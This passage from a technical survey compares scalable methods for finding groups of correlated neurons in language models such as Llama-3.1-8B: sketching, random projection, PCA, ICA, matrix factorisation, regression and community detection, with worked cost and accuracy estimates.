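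That is about as accurate as sampling *c* tokens, but the projection includes every token, which matters a lot for rare units. The two rare units discussed earlier, which each fire on one token in 2,900, usually don't fire together at all in 10,000 tokens. In ten million tokens they fire together about 345 times, and 10,000 projections estimate their correlation of 0.1 to within about 0.01.

Random projection also works for weak correlations. With 20,000 projections, the standard error is 0.007, so pair A's correlation of 0.057 is eight standard errors above zero. Among all of Llama's pairs, we would expect the largest value arising by chance to be about 6.7 standard errors. Computing the projections for all of Llama's neurons takes half an hour on the GPU assumed above, and comparing all the shortened rows takes another minute and a half.

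The number of pairs stays the same, so we still need 421 GB for a full table, or a program that keeps only the strongest neighbours. The error also falls slowly, because halving it takes four times as many projections. Computing 459,000 projections would take as long as the exhaustive comparison.

### Nearest-neighbour graphs

A nearest-neighbour graph links each unit to the units most similar to it. NN-descent builds an approximate version of this graph, starting with random neighbours for each unit. In each round, it compares every unit with the neighbours of its neighbours and keeps the most similar ones. With 20 neighbours, a round takes at most 400 comparisons per unit, so ten rounds for Llama would take up to about 1.8 billion comparisons, or under 2% of all pairs. Shortening the rows with a random projection makes each comparison faster.

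The method relies on neighbours of neighbours tending to be similar, which is true for strong correlations. If units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do units 2 and 3, then units 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least

0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62

If neuron A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can still be as low as −0.5. When links are weak, NN-descent's method of following neighbours may therefore be little better than guessing, and it could miss a small group of weakly linked neurons because no path leads to it. Unlike the hashing methods, NN-descent also gives no guaranteed probability of finding a particular pair.

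Interpretability researchers use such graphs indirectly when they draw two-dimensional maps of learned features with UMAP, which first builds a graph of this kind. But these maps are usually based on the directions of the features, not the inputs on which they fire.

### Count sketches of a covariance matrix

A count sketch replaces the table of all pairs with a much smaller table of *b* buckets. One hash function assigns each pair of units to a bucket, and another gives it a sign, +1 or −1. For each input, we multiply the pair's two activations together, multiply the product by the pair's sign, and add the result to the pair's bucket. To read a pair's total, we multiply the value in its bucket by its sign.

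Suppose three pairs with totals of 500, 3 and 8 share a bucket and have the signs +, − and +. The bucket holds 500 − 3 + 8 = 505. We estimate each pair's total by multiplying the bucket's value by the pair's sign, which gives 505 for the first pair, close to the true total, but −505 for the second, which is badly wrong. In a second table with new hash functions, the second pair will almost certainly share a bucket with different pairs, so we keep several tables and take the median of their estimates for each pair.

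Pagh proves that a single table gives the right answer on average, and that the variance of a reading is at most the sum of the squares of all the entries in the full matrix, divided by *b*. The error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of buckets. If we scale Llama's activations so that the entries are correlations, leave out each unit's correlation with itself, and write *r* for the typical size of the rest, the standard error is about

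*r* × *n* / √*b*

A sketch with 100 million buckets takes up 0.4 GB. If all the neurons are unrelated, the typical correlation *r* comes from chance alone and is 0.0003 for ten million tokens, which gives an error of 0.015. But if *r* is 0.01, the error is 0.46 and the sketch is almost useless. Reducing the error to 0.05 would then take 8.4 billion buckets, or 34 GB. The method is only efficient if a few strong correlations stand out from a background very close to zero. Neurons that respond to the same topics or kinds of text may well violate this condition.

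Pagh also gives stronger guarantees for about 6 log₂ *n* tables, which would be 113 for Llama. If at most *b*/8 entries of the matrix are nonzero, that many tables are enough to recover all of them exactly with high probability. The *b*/20 largest entries also no longer contribute to the error bound, so a few very strong pairs don't distort the estimates for the rest.

Filling the buckets pair by pair would still take *n*² steps per input. Pagh avoids this by building the pair's bucket from two separate hash functions, one for each unit:

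bucket(*i*, *j*) = *h*₁(*i*) + *h*₂(*j*), wrapped around at *b*

The sign is likewise the product of two signs. We can then make one short list of length *b* from the activations with *h*₁ and another with *h*₂, and combine them with a fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying polynomials. This gives the same result as adding every pair to its bucket, and takes on the order of *n* + *b* log *b* steps per input. For 100 million buckets, that is roughly 2.7 billion steps, before constant factors and repeated tables, compared with 421 billion operations for the exact method. *Tensor Sketch* (2025) describes the same technique for speeding up polynomial kernels, a family of similarity measures used elsewhere in machine learning.

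A finished sketch doesn't list the strong pairs, and reading all 105 billion entries to find them would be the full search that the sketch is meant to avoid. Pagh instead numbers the units in binary, which takes 19 digits for Llama, and makes an extra sketch for each digit that includes only the units with a 1 in that position. The digit is a 1 if a large value stays in its bucket in that sketch, and a 0 if it disappears. Another 19 sketches identify the other unit in the pair. A few additional digits form an error-correcting code, so an occasional misreading can be corrected.

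Andersson and Karppa (2026) implemented this method in *Engineering Compressed Matrix Multiplication with the Fast Walsh-Hadamard Transform*. They replaced the Fourier transform with one that needs only additions and subtractions, and found it up to four times faster. On machines with 64 CPU cores, their program was up to 40 times faster than Intel's standard matrix multiplication. The tests used 8-byte numbers and synthetic data in which a few entries dominate the product. GPUs multiply matrices in 2-byte numbers far faster than these CPUs do, so we can't expect the same advantage for neuron activations.

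### Sketching matrices with trillions of entries

For sparse data, it is simpler to skip the Fourier transform and add only the pairs that occur. In *Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS) for Online Sparse Estimation*, Dai, Desai and colleagues (2020) did this for a data set with 17 million short DNA sequences as features. Its correlation matrix has 144 trillion distinct entries and would take up half a petabyte.

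They observed that most of what goes into the buckets is noise from unrelated pairs. Their active-sampling method therefore adds every pair only during an initial exploration period. After that, it adds a pair only if the sketch's current estimate for it exceeds a threshold that rises as more data arrive. Most unrelated pairs fall below the threshold and stop adding noise to the estimates for other pairs.

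Dai and colleagues tested this on the DNA data and on a web-address data set with around a million features. They calculated the average true correlation of the 1,000 pairs that each method ranked highest.

| Data | Memory | Plain count sketch | Active sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 20 MB | 0.439 | 0.979 |
| Web addresses | 200 MB | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| DNA | 200 MB | 0.023 | 0.087 |
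| DNA | 2 GB | 0.347 | 0.998 |
| DNA | 20 GB | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Active sampling cuts memory use by up to a factor of ten, but a sketch that is far too small still fails. Processing the DNA data took 12 to 15 hours on one GPU. The averages show that the top-ranked pairs are real, but not how many other strong pairs the method missed, because the full matrix was too large to compute. On five smaller data sets with known correlations, active sampling did at least as well as the plain sketch. On one of them, another method that keeps the largest entries outside the sketch did better.

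Users can set a limit on the probability of dropping a strong pair. The proof of this limit assumes a single table, normally distributed averages and pairs that vary independently. With a limit of 5% for the first selection, the method dropped 0.6% of strong pairs in simulated data and 1.4% in resampled real data. The method also requires independent inputs in random order. For a language model, we would have to shuffle tokens from many documents, or the exploration period might cover only a few topics.

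In the setting of Shilov and colleagues, a plain sketch with five tables of 100 million buckets would use 2 GB, far less than a hash table of all pairs. If the top-five places went to neurons at random, noise from other pairs would give each reading a standard deviation of about 49. The sketch could therefore detect links with several hundred joint appearances, but not a link with 20. For these short top-five lists, counting exactly between two layers at a time is a better way to save memory.

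### Searching for weak correlations in subquadratic time

Theorists looking for a way around the curse of weak outliers often study the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988. Among *n* light bulbs that blink at random, two have a correlation of ρ, and the task is to find them in subquadratic time, which grows more slowly than *n*².

The first solution without ρ in the exponent came from Gregory Valiant, in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*. The basic idea is to compare groups instead of single units:

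1. Divide the units at random into about *n*^(2/3) groups.
2. Add up the activations in each group, so that each group has a single row.
3. Compare all pairs of groups. The pair of groups that contains the two correlated units should have the highest score.
4. Compare the individual units in those two groups.

With the group size tuned, this takes time proportional to about *n*^1.62 times a power of 1/ρ. Llama's neurons would form about 5,900 groups of 77, with 18 million pairs of groups. But each group score includes 77 × 77, or about 5,900, pairs of neurons, and at most one of them is the pair we want. We would need around 66 million tokens to make a correlation of 0.057 stand out from the other pairs, and running Llama on them takes about three hours. An exhaustive comparison can find the same pair in 20,000 independent tokens, which takes 84 seconds. These figures assume units that are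 on about half the time, as in the light bulb problem.

Valiant's full algorithm needs fewer real inputs because it creates artificial ones. It represents on and off as +1 and −1, and makes each artificial input by multiplying each unit's values on several randomly chosen real inputs. Multiplying *q* inputs turns a correlation of ρ into ρ^*q*. With *q* = 3, correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.125 and 0.001, so the stronger correlation is 125 times the weaker one instead of five times.

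The guarantee applies to on/off data in which all but about *n*^1.3 pairs have correlations no larger than some background level τ. For Llama, this allows roughly one exception in 4,600 pairs. The algorithm then finds every pair with a correlation of at least ρ, with a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows. For *T* inputs, the time is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

*T* × *n*^(1.79 + 4 log ρ / log τ)

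For ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the exponent is 2.39, which makes the method slower than comparing every pair. Karppa and colleagues group the units and create the artificial inputs in a single matrix multiplication, which lowers the exponent for detecting the right groups to 1.67 in this example. Listing the pairs takes extra time for every pair above the background level, including those too weak to be of interest. If more than about one pair in 2,400 has a correlation above 0.01, this step alone takes longer than comparing every pair.

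Raw activations first have to be converted to binary data. Random hyperplanes can do this, but they shrink a correlation of 0.5 to 0.33 and one of 0.057 to 0.036. *Explicit Correlation Amplifiers for Finding Outlier Correlations in Deterministic Subquadratic Time* (Karppa, Kaski and colleagues, 2020) later presented a version for binary data that makes no random choices, so it can't miss a pair through bad luck. Karppa and colleagues describe its speed advantage as more modest. They also show that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can keep a fixed advantage over *n*² as the strong correlations get closer to the background.

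These running times depend on matrix multiplication methods that are fast in theory but, as Andersson and Karppa note, widely considered impractical. With ordinary multiplication, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, the exponent for the light bulb problem is 2 in both Valiant's analysis and that of Karppa and colleagues, so the advantage disappears. Karppa and colleagues concede that their work arguably goes in the wrong direction for practical use, because it relies even more on fast multiplication.

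Valiant's full algorithm compares all pairs directly if it would need at least as many artificial inputs as there are units. It needs at least *n*^(3/4) × (log *n*)⁵ artificial inputs, which is 6.6 billion for Llama's 459,000 neurons, so the algorithm as written would run an exhaustive search. The large logarithmic factor comes from the proof, and a practical version could probably work with far fewer artificial inputs.

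## Factorising activations instead of comparing pairs

The methods so far score pairs of units and leave the grouping for later. Matrix factorisation looks for groups directly. It approximates the activation matrix *X*, with *n* rows for the units and *T* columns for the inputs, by the product of two thinner matrices:

*X* ≈ *ZY*

Each of the *k* columns of *Z* is a factor, which gives every unit a weight. The matching row of *Y* shows how strongly that factor is present on each input. Units with large weights in the same factor tend to vary together. With 100 factors for all 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, *Z* has 46 million entries, compared with 105 billion pairs of neurons.

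### Principal components

If we standardise each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the matrix *C* = *XX*ᵀ/*T* contains the correlation between every pair of units. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of activations with the largest variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. These weights are the leading eigenvector of *C*, and the variance is its eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance possible at right angles to the earlier ones.

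A group of *m* neurons that all have a correlation of *r* with one another, and none with other neurons, produces a component with equal weights on its members and an eigenvalue of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

A hundred neurons with correlations of 0.1 therefore have an eigenvalue of 10.9, while a neuron unrelated to all the others has an eigenvalue of 1.

We can find the leading components without computing *C*. A randomised method starts with, say, 100 random sets of weights and improves them over several passes through the text:

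1. For each token, compute the weighted sum of the activations for each set of weights.
2. Multiply the token's activations by each of these sums, and add the results to a running total for each set.
3. After the last token, the totals are proportional to *C* times the starting weights. Multiplying by *C* stretches each direction by its eigenvalue, so the totals lean towards the leading components.
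4. Put the totals at right angles to one another, scale them to length 1, and start the next pass with them.

For all of Llama's neurons, this takes 184 million operations per token, about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, and the totals take up 0.18 GB. Four passes over ten million tokens, rerunning the model each time, take under two hours on the GPU assumed above, while comparing all pairs takes 12 hours.

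### The noise edge

Measured correlations contain random errors, so even unrelated neurons produce some eigenvalues above 1. For standardised, independent data, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has an upper limit of

(1 + √(*n*/*T*))²

One layer of Llama has 14,336 neurons. With 143,360 tokens, ten times the number of neurons, the limit is 1.73. Components above this limit are unlikely to come from chance alone.

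Noise also raises the eigenvalue of a real group, so a group stands out once its true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(*n*/*T*), or 1.32 in this example. A group of six neurons needs correlations of about 0.06 to reach this threshold, and a single pair needs 0.32. If we compare pairs directly on the same tokens, a correlation of 0.015 is enough to stand out among the layer's 103 million pairs. PCA combines evidence from many weak correlations, so it is more sensitive than direct comparison only for groups of more than about 20 neurons.

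These figures assume independent tokens. If each neuron's activations on neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, and this correlation decays exponentially with distance, the edge for unrelated neurons rises from 1.73 to about 4.5. Using 1.73 as the threshold would then produce many spurious components. Leaving gaps between the recorded tokens reduces this problem. Neurons that fire very rarely can also produce spurious components, because a single shared firing can give two neurons a correlation of 1, which is enough to produce an eigenvalue of at least 2.

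Neuroscientists have used the edge for years to count cell assemblies. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, tested this method on simulated recordings of 40 neurons over 8,000 time windows. The recordings contained up to ten assemblies of four neurons, with each assembly active in 0.5% of the windows. The number of eigenvalues above the edge matched the number of assemblies if the members fired at least five times as fast as usual when their assembly was active. With weaker bursts, the method undercounted. It also needed more time windows than neurons.

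In real recordings, components above the edge can still be false groups. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* describes some in which no neuron had a particularly large weight. An extra test discarded components whose weights looked like random draws from a normal distribution.

### When groups share neurons

Because principal components have to be at right angles, they often mix groups that share members. Imagine three neurons and two groups that are active independently and equally often. Neurons 1 and 2 form one group, and neurons 2 and 3 form the other. The covariance matrix is proportional to

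| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Its leading component has weights proportional to (1, 2, 1), which combines both groups, and the next has (1, 0, −1), which contrasts two neurons that have no direct connection. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulation with two assemblies of five neurons that shared two members. They also found that assemblies in the brains of awake rats typically overlap.

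Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the separate groups. It assumes that the rows of *Y* are statistically independent, and it uses the shape of their distributions, which a covariance matrix doesn't contain. A group that is active on 1% of tokens has a value of zero on most tokens and a large value on a few. Excess kurtosis is one measure of such heavy tails. It is the average fourth power of the standardised values, minus 3, and is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for this group. An equal mixture of two such groups has half that excess kurtosis. ICA therefore rescales the principal components to equal variance and then rotates them to make their distributions as unlike bell curves as possible.

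Recent work in neuroscience combines the two methods. For example, *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* uses PCA and the noise edge to determine the number of assemblies, and FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, to find each neuron's weight in them.

ICA has a shorter history in language models, mostly on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that the components seem to correspond mostly to meanings. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The standard algorithm often failed to converge, succeeding on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers when run on a million token positions. Scaling each activation vector to length 1 first raised this to 8 layers, and accepting a layer once 95%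 of its components had stabilised raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

Human annotators then labelled 150 randomly chosen components that had converged, and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested these 127 on new prompts and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored highest of all components on a sentence about a tank and healers in a video game, but ranked 471st on a sentence about a manager and a team at work.

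This is good evidence that ICA components are often interpretable, but they give weights to residual-stream dimensions, so researchers would have to run ICA on MLP activations to find groups of neurons. The search for heavy tails may also favour narrow patterns, since Liu and Han found that the components with the highest kurtosis tended to need the least preceding text to become active. The assumption of independence is also only an approximation, as *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out.

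### Factors that only add up

In non-negative matrix factorisation, all the entries of *Z* and *Y* are zero or positive, so factors can add to each other but never cancel out. On images of faces, the method tends to find parts such as eyes and noses. It can't represent the negative activations of gated neurons, however. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, therefore restrict only *Y* and allow weights of either sign in *Z*. They minimise

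Σ (*X* − *ZY*)²

over all entries of the matrix, and allow only 1% of the neurons in each factor to have a nonzero weight (5% for GPT-2 Small). In a layer of Llama, that is 143 neurons. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With *Y* fixed, it computes the best *Z* by linear regression and keeps the largest weights in each column. With *Z* fixed, it multiplies each entry of *Y* by a positive number chosen to reduce the error, so no entry can become negative.

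They applied this to single layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 factors. The text was 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini also described each factor from the tokens with the largest entries in *Y*, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. Over 75% of the factors matched the activations on the fitting sentences more closely than those on the unrelated ones. This was about as good as public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than autoencoders with 100 latents that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences. They concede that the small autoencoders were hard to train and might do better with more tuning.

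To test whether the factors affect the output, the researchers amplified one factor at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the text expressed the factor's concept and how fluent it was. The factors scored higher than both kinds of autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on unrelated sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

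The comparison with public autoencoders probably favours the factors, because they came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the autoencoder features were a random sample from dictionaries trained on general text. In later layers, the descriptions came from the words a feature promotes, so a feature could score well just by promoting those words. This problem applies to all the methods, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

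Another experiment shows why it helps to let groups overlap. Shafran and colleagues found factors for all seven days of the week and separated the neurons that these factors share from those that belong to only one day. They then amplified each set in GPT-2 Large. The shared neurons raised the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons specific to Monday raised "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered every other day. The other days' neurons had similar effects, with two small exceptions: Thursday's also raised "Wednesday", and Saturday's also raised "Sunday". A method that allowed each neuron only one group would have to separate the shared neurons from most of the days they help to represent.

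### One module per neuron

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divide neurons from all layers into *K* non-overlapping modules. They simultaneously divide the text samples into *K* matching groups, so that each module is especially active on its own samples. We can think of this as a very simple factorisation in which each neuron belongs to one factor and all neurons in a factor have equal weight.

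For each neuron and sample, they average the size of the activation over the sample's tokens and standardise the result across samples. They then maximise the product of two quantities:

- the average standardised activation over all pairs of a neuron and a sample in the same module
- the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples

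Without the second quantity, a split into one huge module and many tiny ones could score well. The harmonic mean is very sensitive to small values, so a single tiny module lowers the score sharply.

The algorithm, called IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. It never compares pairs of neurons, so the work per round grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than quadratically.

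Yu and colleagues tested IterD on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with two versions of *k*-means, hierarchical clustering, spectral clustering (which groups neurons using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix) and spectral co-clustering (which groups neurons and samples together). With ten modules in the largest model, IterD scored 25.2 million on the combined objective, and the best of the other methods scored 16.9 million. Since IterD directly maximises this objective and the other methods do not, the result mainly shows that the algorithm works as intended.

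Their other test is more informative. They described each sample by its average activation in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the sample's category, such as mathematics or translation. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on new samples for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Modules | Best baseline | IterD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 75.4% |
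| 15 | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 79.9% | 81.8% |

The modules clearly contain information about the type of text, but so do those from much simpler methods. They are also very large. This model has about 530,000 neurons, so ten modules average about 53,000 each, and the objective rewards similar sizes even if the model's functions differ in size. Yu and colleagues labelled modules "Algorithmic Programming" or "Writing" from the samples that activate them most, but did not report switching a module off to see whether the model loses the labelled ability. The method seems better suited to mapping topics roughly than to finding mechanisms like the six neurons for "an".

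### Predicting one layer from another

Regression offers another alternative to scoring each pair separately. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which predicts the activations in a later layer from those in an earlier one. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the activation matrices of the two layers, it looks for the weights *A* that minimise

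Σ (*X*₂ − *A*ᵀ*X*₁)² + λ Σ |*A*|

As in the graphical lasso, the penalty in the second term sets many weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the proposed links. Like a partial correlation, each weight accounts for the other units in the earlier layer. The links have a direction because an earlier layer can affect a later one but not the reverse.

Yin and colleagues describe the method as scalable, but they mean in comparison with methods that intervene on the model or compute gradients. For *D* units per layer and *M* inputs, they give a cost proportional to

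*MD*² / √ε

where ε is how far the result may be from the best possible one. The cost is still quadratic in the number of units. Correlating every unit in one layer with every unit in the other takes 2*MD*² operations, or 41 seconds for two layers of Llama and ten million tokens. With ε at 0.0001, CircuitLasso would take on the order of 100 times as long. It saves time elsewhere, since it runs the model once per input and never computes gradients. Its main competitor, EAP-ig, needs a second forward pass and a backward pass for each input.

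CircuitLasso was tested on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. The "neurons" in this test include the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 links, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig. Missed links accounted for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It took 16 seconds, while EAP-ig took 49.

There is less evidence that the links are real in large models. In a case study with autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often appear in the same sentences of the data set. The study used 8,551 sentences and more than 29,000 features per layer, so without the penalty many different sets of weights would have fitted the data perfectly.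 CircuitLasso may also miss redundant units. If two earlier units are identical, any division of the weight between them fits equally well and has the same penalty, so one of them can disappear from the result.

CircuitLasso also found features that carry gender information in Gemma 2 9B eight times faster than an intervention-based method. The two methods gave similar accuracy after the gender features were removed and the classifier was retrained. The test ranked the features of a single layer, so it doesn't show whether the links between layers are correct.

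### Choosing and checking the factors

A pair score depends only on the two units and the recording, but a factor also depends on how many factors we ask for. The noise edge suggests a number for PCA, at least when tokens are independent, but the other methods have no comparable rule. Shafran and colleagues found that using more factors usually improved the match between factors and their descriptions, but made it worse in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules from 10 to 20, their programming module split into several more specialised ones, and neither number is clearly right.

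The same recording can also have several equally good factorisations. For any invertible *k*-by-*k* matrix *R*,

*ZY* = (*ZR*)(*R*⁻¹*Y*)

so we can mix the factors and adjust *Y* to match without changing the fit. PCA rules out most mixtures by requiring right angles, but if two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, a slightly different sample of text can rotate one into the other. The conditions that *Y* is non-negative and *Z* is sparse also rule out many mixtures. However, the algorithm of Shafran and colleagues starts from random numbers and can settle on different solutions. They did not compare starting points, so it is unclear how many of their factors would reappear in a second run.

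To turn a factor into a list of neurons, we also need a cutoff for the weights. Keeping a fixed share of the neurons is simple, but in a layer of Llama, a 1% limit could include up to 137 others alongside a real group of six. It is safer to look for a gap in the sorted weights and check whether the same neurons have the largest weights in several runs.

### Sparse autoencoders as factorisations

A sparse autoencoder has much the same form as these methods. It reconstructs the activation matrix as *ZY* plus a constant, where the columns of *Z* are the learned directions and *Y* contains the latents' activations. It can have more latents than there are neurons because only a few are active on each token. On new text, an autoencoder computes *Y* with a fixed formula, whereas semi-nonnegative factorisation has to solve for it again.

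If the autoencoder's input is the neurons of an MLP layer, its directions also summarise which neurons vary together. Write *z*ᵢₘ for the weight of neuron *i* in the direction of latent *m*. If the latents vary independently, the covariance of neurons *i* and *j* in the rebuilt activations is

Σₘ *z*ᵢₘ × *z*ⱼₘ × var(*y*ₘ)

A latent with a variance of 4 and weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two neurons therefore adds 0.6 to their covariance. Two neurons have a high covariance if their weights are large and of the same sign in the same frequently active latents. When latents fire together, the formula must include an extra term for each pair of latents.

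This summary can be larger than a table of pairs. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents for one layer of Llama has 470 million weights in *Z*, while the layer has 103 million pairs of neurons. But the summary makes the description of each token smaller, since a token might need 50 active latents instead of 14,336 activations. Unlike a table of pair scores, the latents also show on which tokens a group is active. However, the summary leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it can change with the random initialisation. Features that combine many neurons are probably the least stable, since the transcoder features that reappear after retraining are mostly neuron-like.

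## Turning pair scores into groups

Researchers usually keep only the pairs that score above a threshold. For example, Shilov and colleagues keep two neurons as a pair if they appear together at least five times and have a *z*-score of at least 8. The pairs that are kept form a co-activation graph, in which each node is a neuron and each link is weighted by the pair's score. Such graphs predate the work on large language models. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) built one for each fully connected layer of a classifier, with links weighted by how often two neurons were active together. The next step is to divide the graph into groups.

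### Components, trees and eigenvectors

The simplest method puts two units in the same group whenever a path of links connects them. These groups are called connected components, and a program can find them in a single pass over the links. But one stray link is enough to join two groups.

Chance alone can produce many stray links. Two independent neurons that each make the top-five lists of Shilov and colleagues on 1,740 of ten million prompts, half the average, should appear together 0.3 times. If they appear together five times, their *z*-score is 8.5, so they pass both thresholds. This happens to about one independent pair in 60,000. But among 100,000 such neurons, each would have 1.7 accidental links on average. Once that average exceeds one, random links start to join a large share of the neurons into a single component, in this case about two-thirds.

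Hierarchical clustering is less sensitive to single links than connected components. The code in NeuroX defines the distance between two neurons as 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is their correlation. It starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance, until that distance exceeds 0.5. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and neuron C has correlations of 0.6 with A and 0.3 with B. A and B merge first. C's average correlation with them is 0.45, so it stays out. Connected components with a threshold of 0.5 would include C because of its correlation with A.

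This method needs the full table of pairs, which is manageable for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B but very large for the whole model. It also never undoes a merge, so an early mistake affects every later merge. NeuroX's default cutoff finds only near-duplicates, which suits one of its uses, picking one random neuron from each cluster to get a set without redundancy. Finding more weakly related neurons would need a much looser cutoff.

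Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, usually the Laplacian, which has each node's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative link weights elsewhere. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar values to strongly linked nodes. To find *k* groups, a program computes *k* eigenvectors, describes each node by its *k* values, and runs *k*-means on them. The method can work directly on the list of links, but we have to choose *k* in advance, and small fragments can use up the eigenvectors. Every disconnected piece of the graph has an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero, so if there are 10,000 pieces, the first 5,000 eigenvectors may contain no information about the groups inside the largest piece.

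### Modularity and its resolution limit

Community detection methods give each possible division of the graph a score and search for the division with the highest one. The best-known score is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected by chance:

*Q* = Σ [*l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²]

The sum runs over all groups. *L* is the number of links in the graph, *l*ₛ is the number inside group *s*, and *d*ₛ is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. The second term is the share of links we would expect inside the group if every node kept its number of links but connected at random.

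Since the expected share depends on the size of the whole graph, merging small groups that are clearly separate can increase modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of 30 groups arranged in a ring. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link to the next group. Keeping the 30 groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. If the ring had fewer than 22 of these same groups, keeping them separate would give a higher modularity than pairing them.

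In general, two groups joined by one link, each with one more link to the rest of the graph, can merge if both have fewer than

√(*L*/2)

internal links. In a graph with ten million links, the limit is 2,236. A group of 67 neurons has 2,211 internal links even if every pair is linked, so it could disappear into a larger group. The six neurons for "an" have at most 15 links among them, and a graph would need to have fewer than 450 links for modularity to reliably keep such a group separate. If groups share many links with the rest of the graph, the limit can rise to a quarter of all links. These figures assume that all links have equal weight. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports more favourable results for graphs with suitably weighted links.

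One remedy is to multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter γ, with higher values producing smaller groups. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. On test graphs with groups of very different sizes, no single value recovered the true groups, even when other methods found them easily. This is a serious problem in practice because groups in real graphs usually vary widely in size, according to the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009).

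Modularity may also be a poor match for links weighted by *z*-scores. A *z*-score already accounts for how often each neuron fires, and modularity would then also correct for each neuron's total link weight. This would penalise neurons that have many real partners.

### The Constant Potts Model

Shilov and colleagues use a different score, the Constant Potts Model (CPM), which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed as a simple way to avoid the resolution limit. It replaces the expected share of links with a constant:

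*H* = Σ [*e*_c − γ × *n*_c(*n*_c − 1)/2]

Here *e*_c is the total weight of the links inside group *c*, and *n*_c is the number of units in it. Each link adds its weight to the group's score, and each pair of members lowers the score by γ, whether they are linked or not. A group of one unit scores zero.

Six neurons have 15 pairs. If the average weight per pair is 300, the total is 4,500. With γ at 256, we subtract 15 × 256 = 3,840, so the group scores +660, which is better than keeping the six neurons separate. With γ at 512, we subtract 7,680, so the group scores −3,180 and splits. Some members can still stay together if their links are stronger than average. For example, three neurons with an average weight of 600 among themselves would score 3 × (600 − 512) = +264.

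When the weights are *z*-scores, dividing γ by √*T* gives the average phi coefficient that a group needs, because a *z*-score is phi times √*T*. For ten million prompts, √*T* is 3,162. The table shows the six values of γ that Shilov and colleagues use, with the score of our six-neuron group at each.

| γ | Average phi needed | Score of the six-neuron group |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.010 | +4,020 |
| 64 | 0.020 | +3,540 |
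| 128 | 0.040 | +2,580 |
| 256 | 0.081 | +660 |
| 512 | 0.162 | −3,180 |
| 1,024 | 0.324 | −10,860 |

A recording of a different length needs a different γ. With four times as many prompts, the *z*-scores of real links double, so we would have to double γ to get the same groups.

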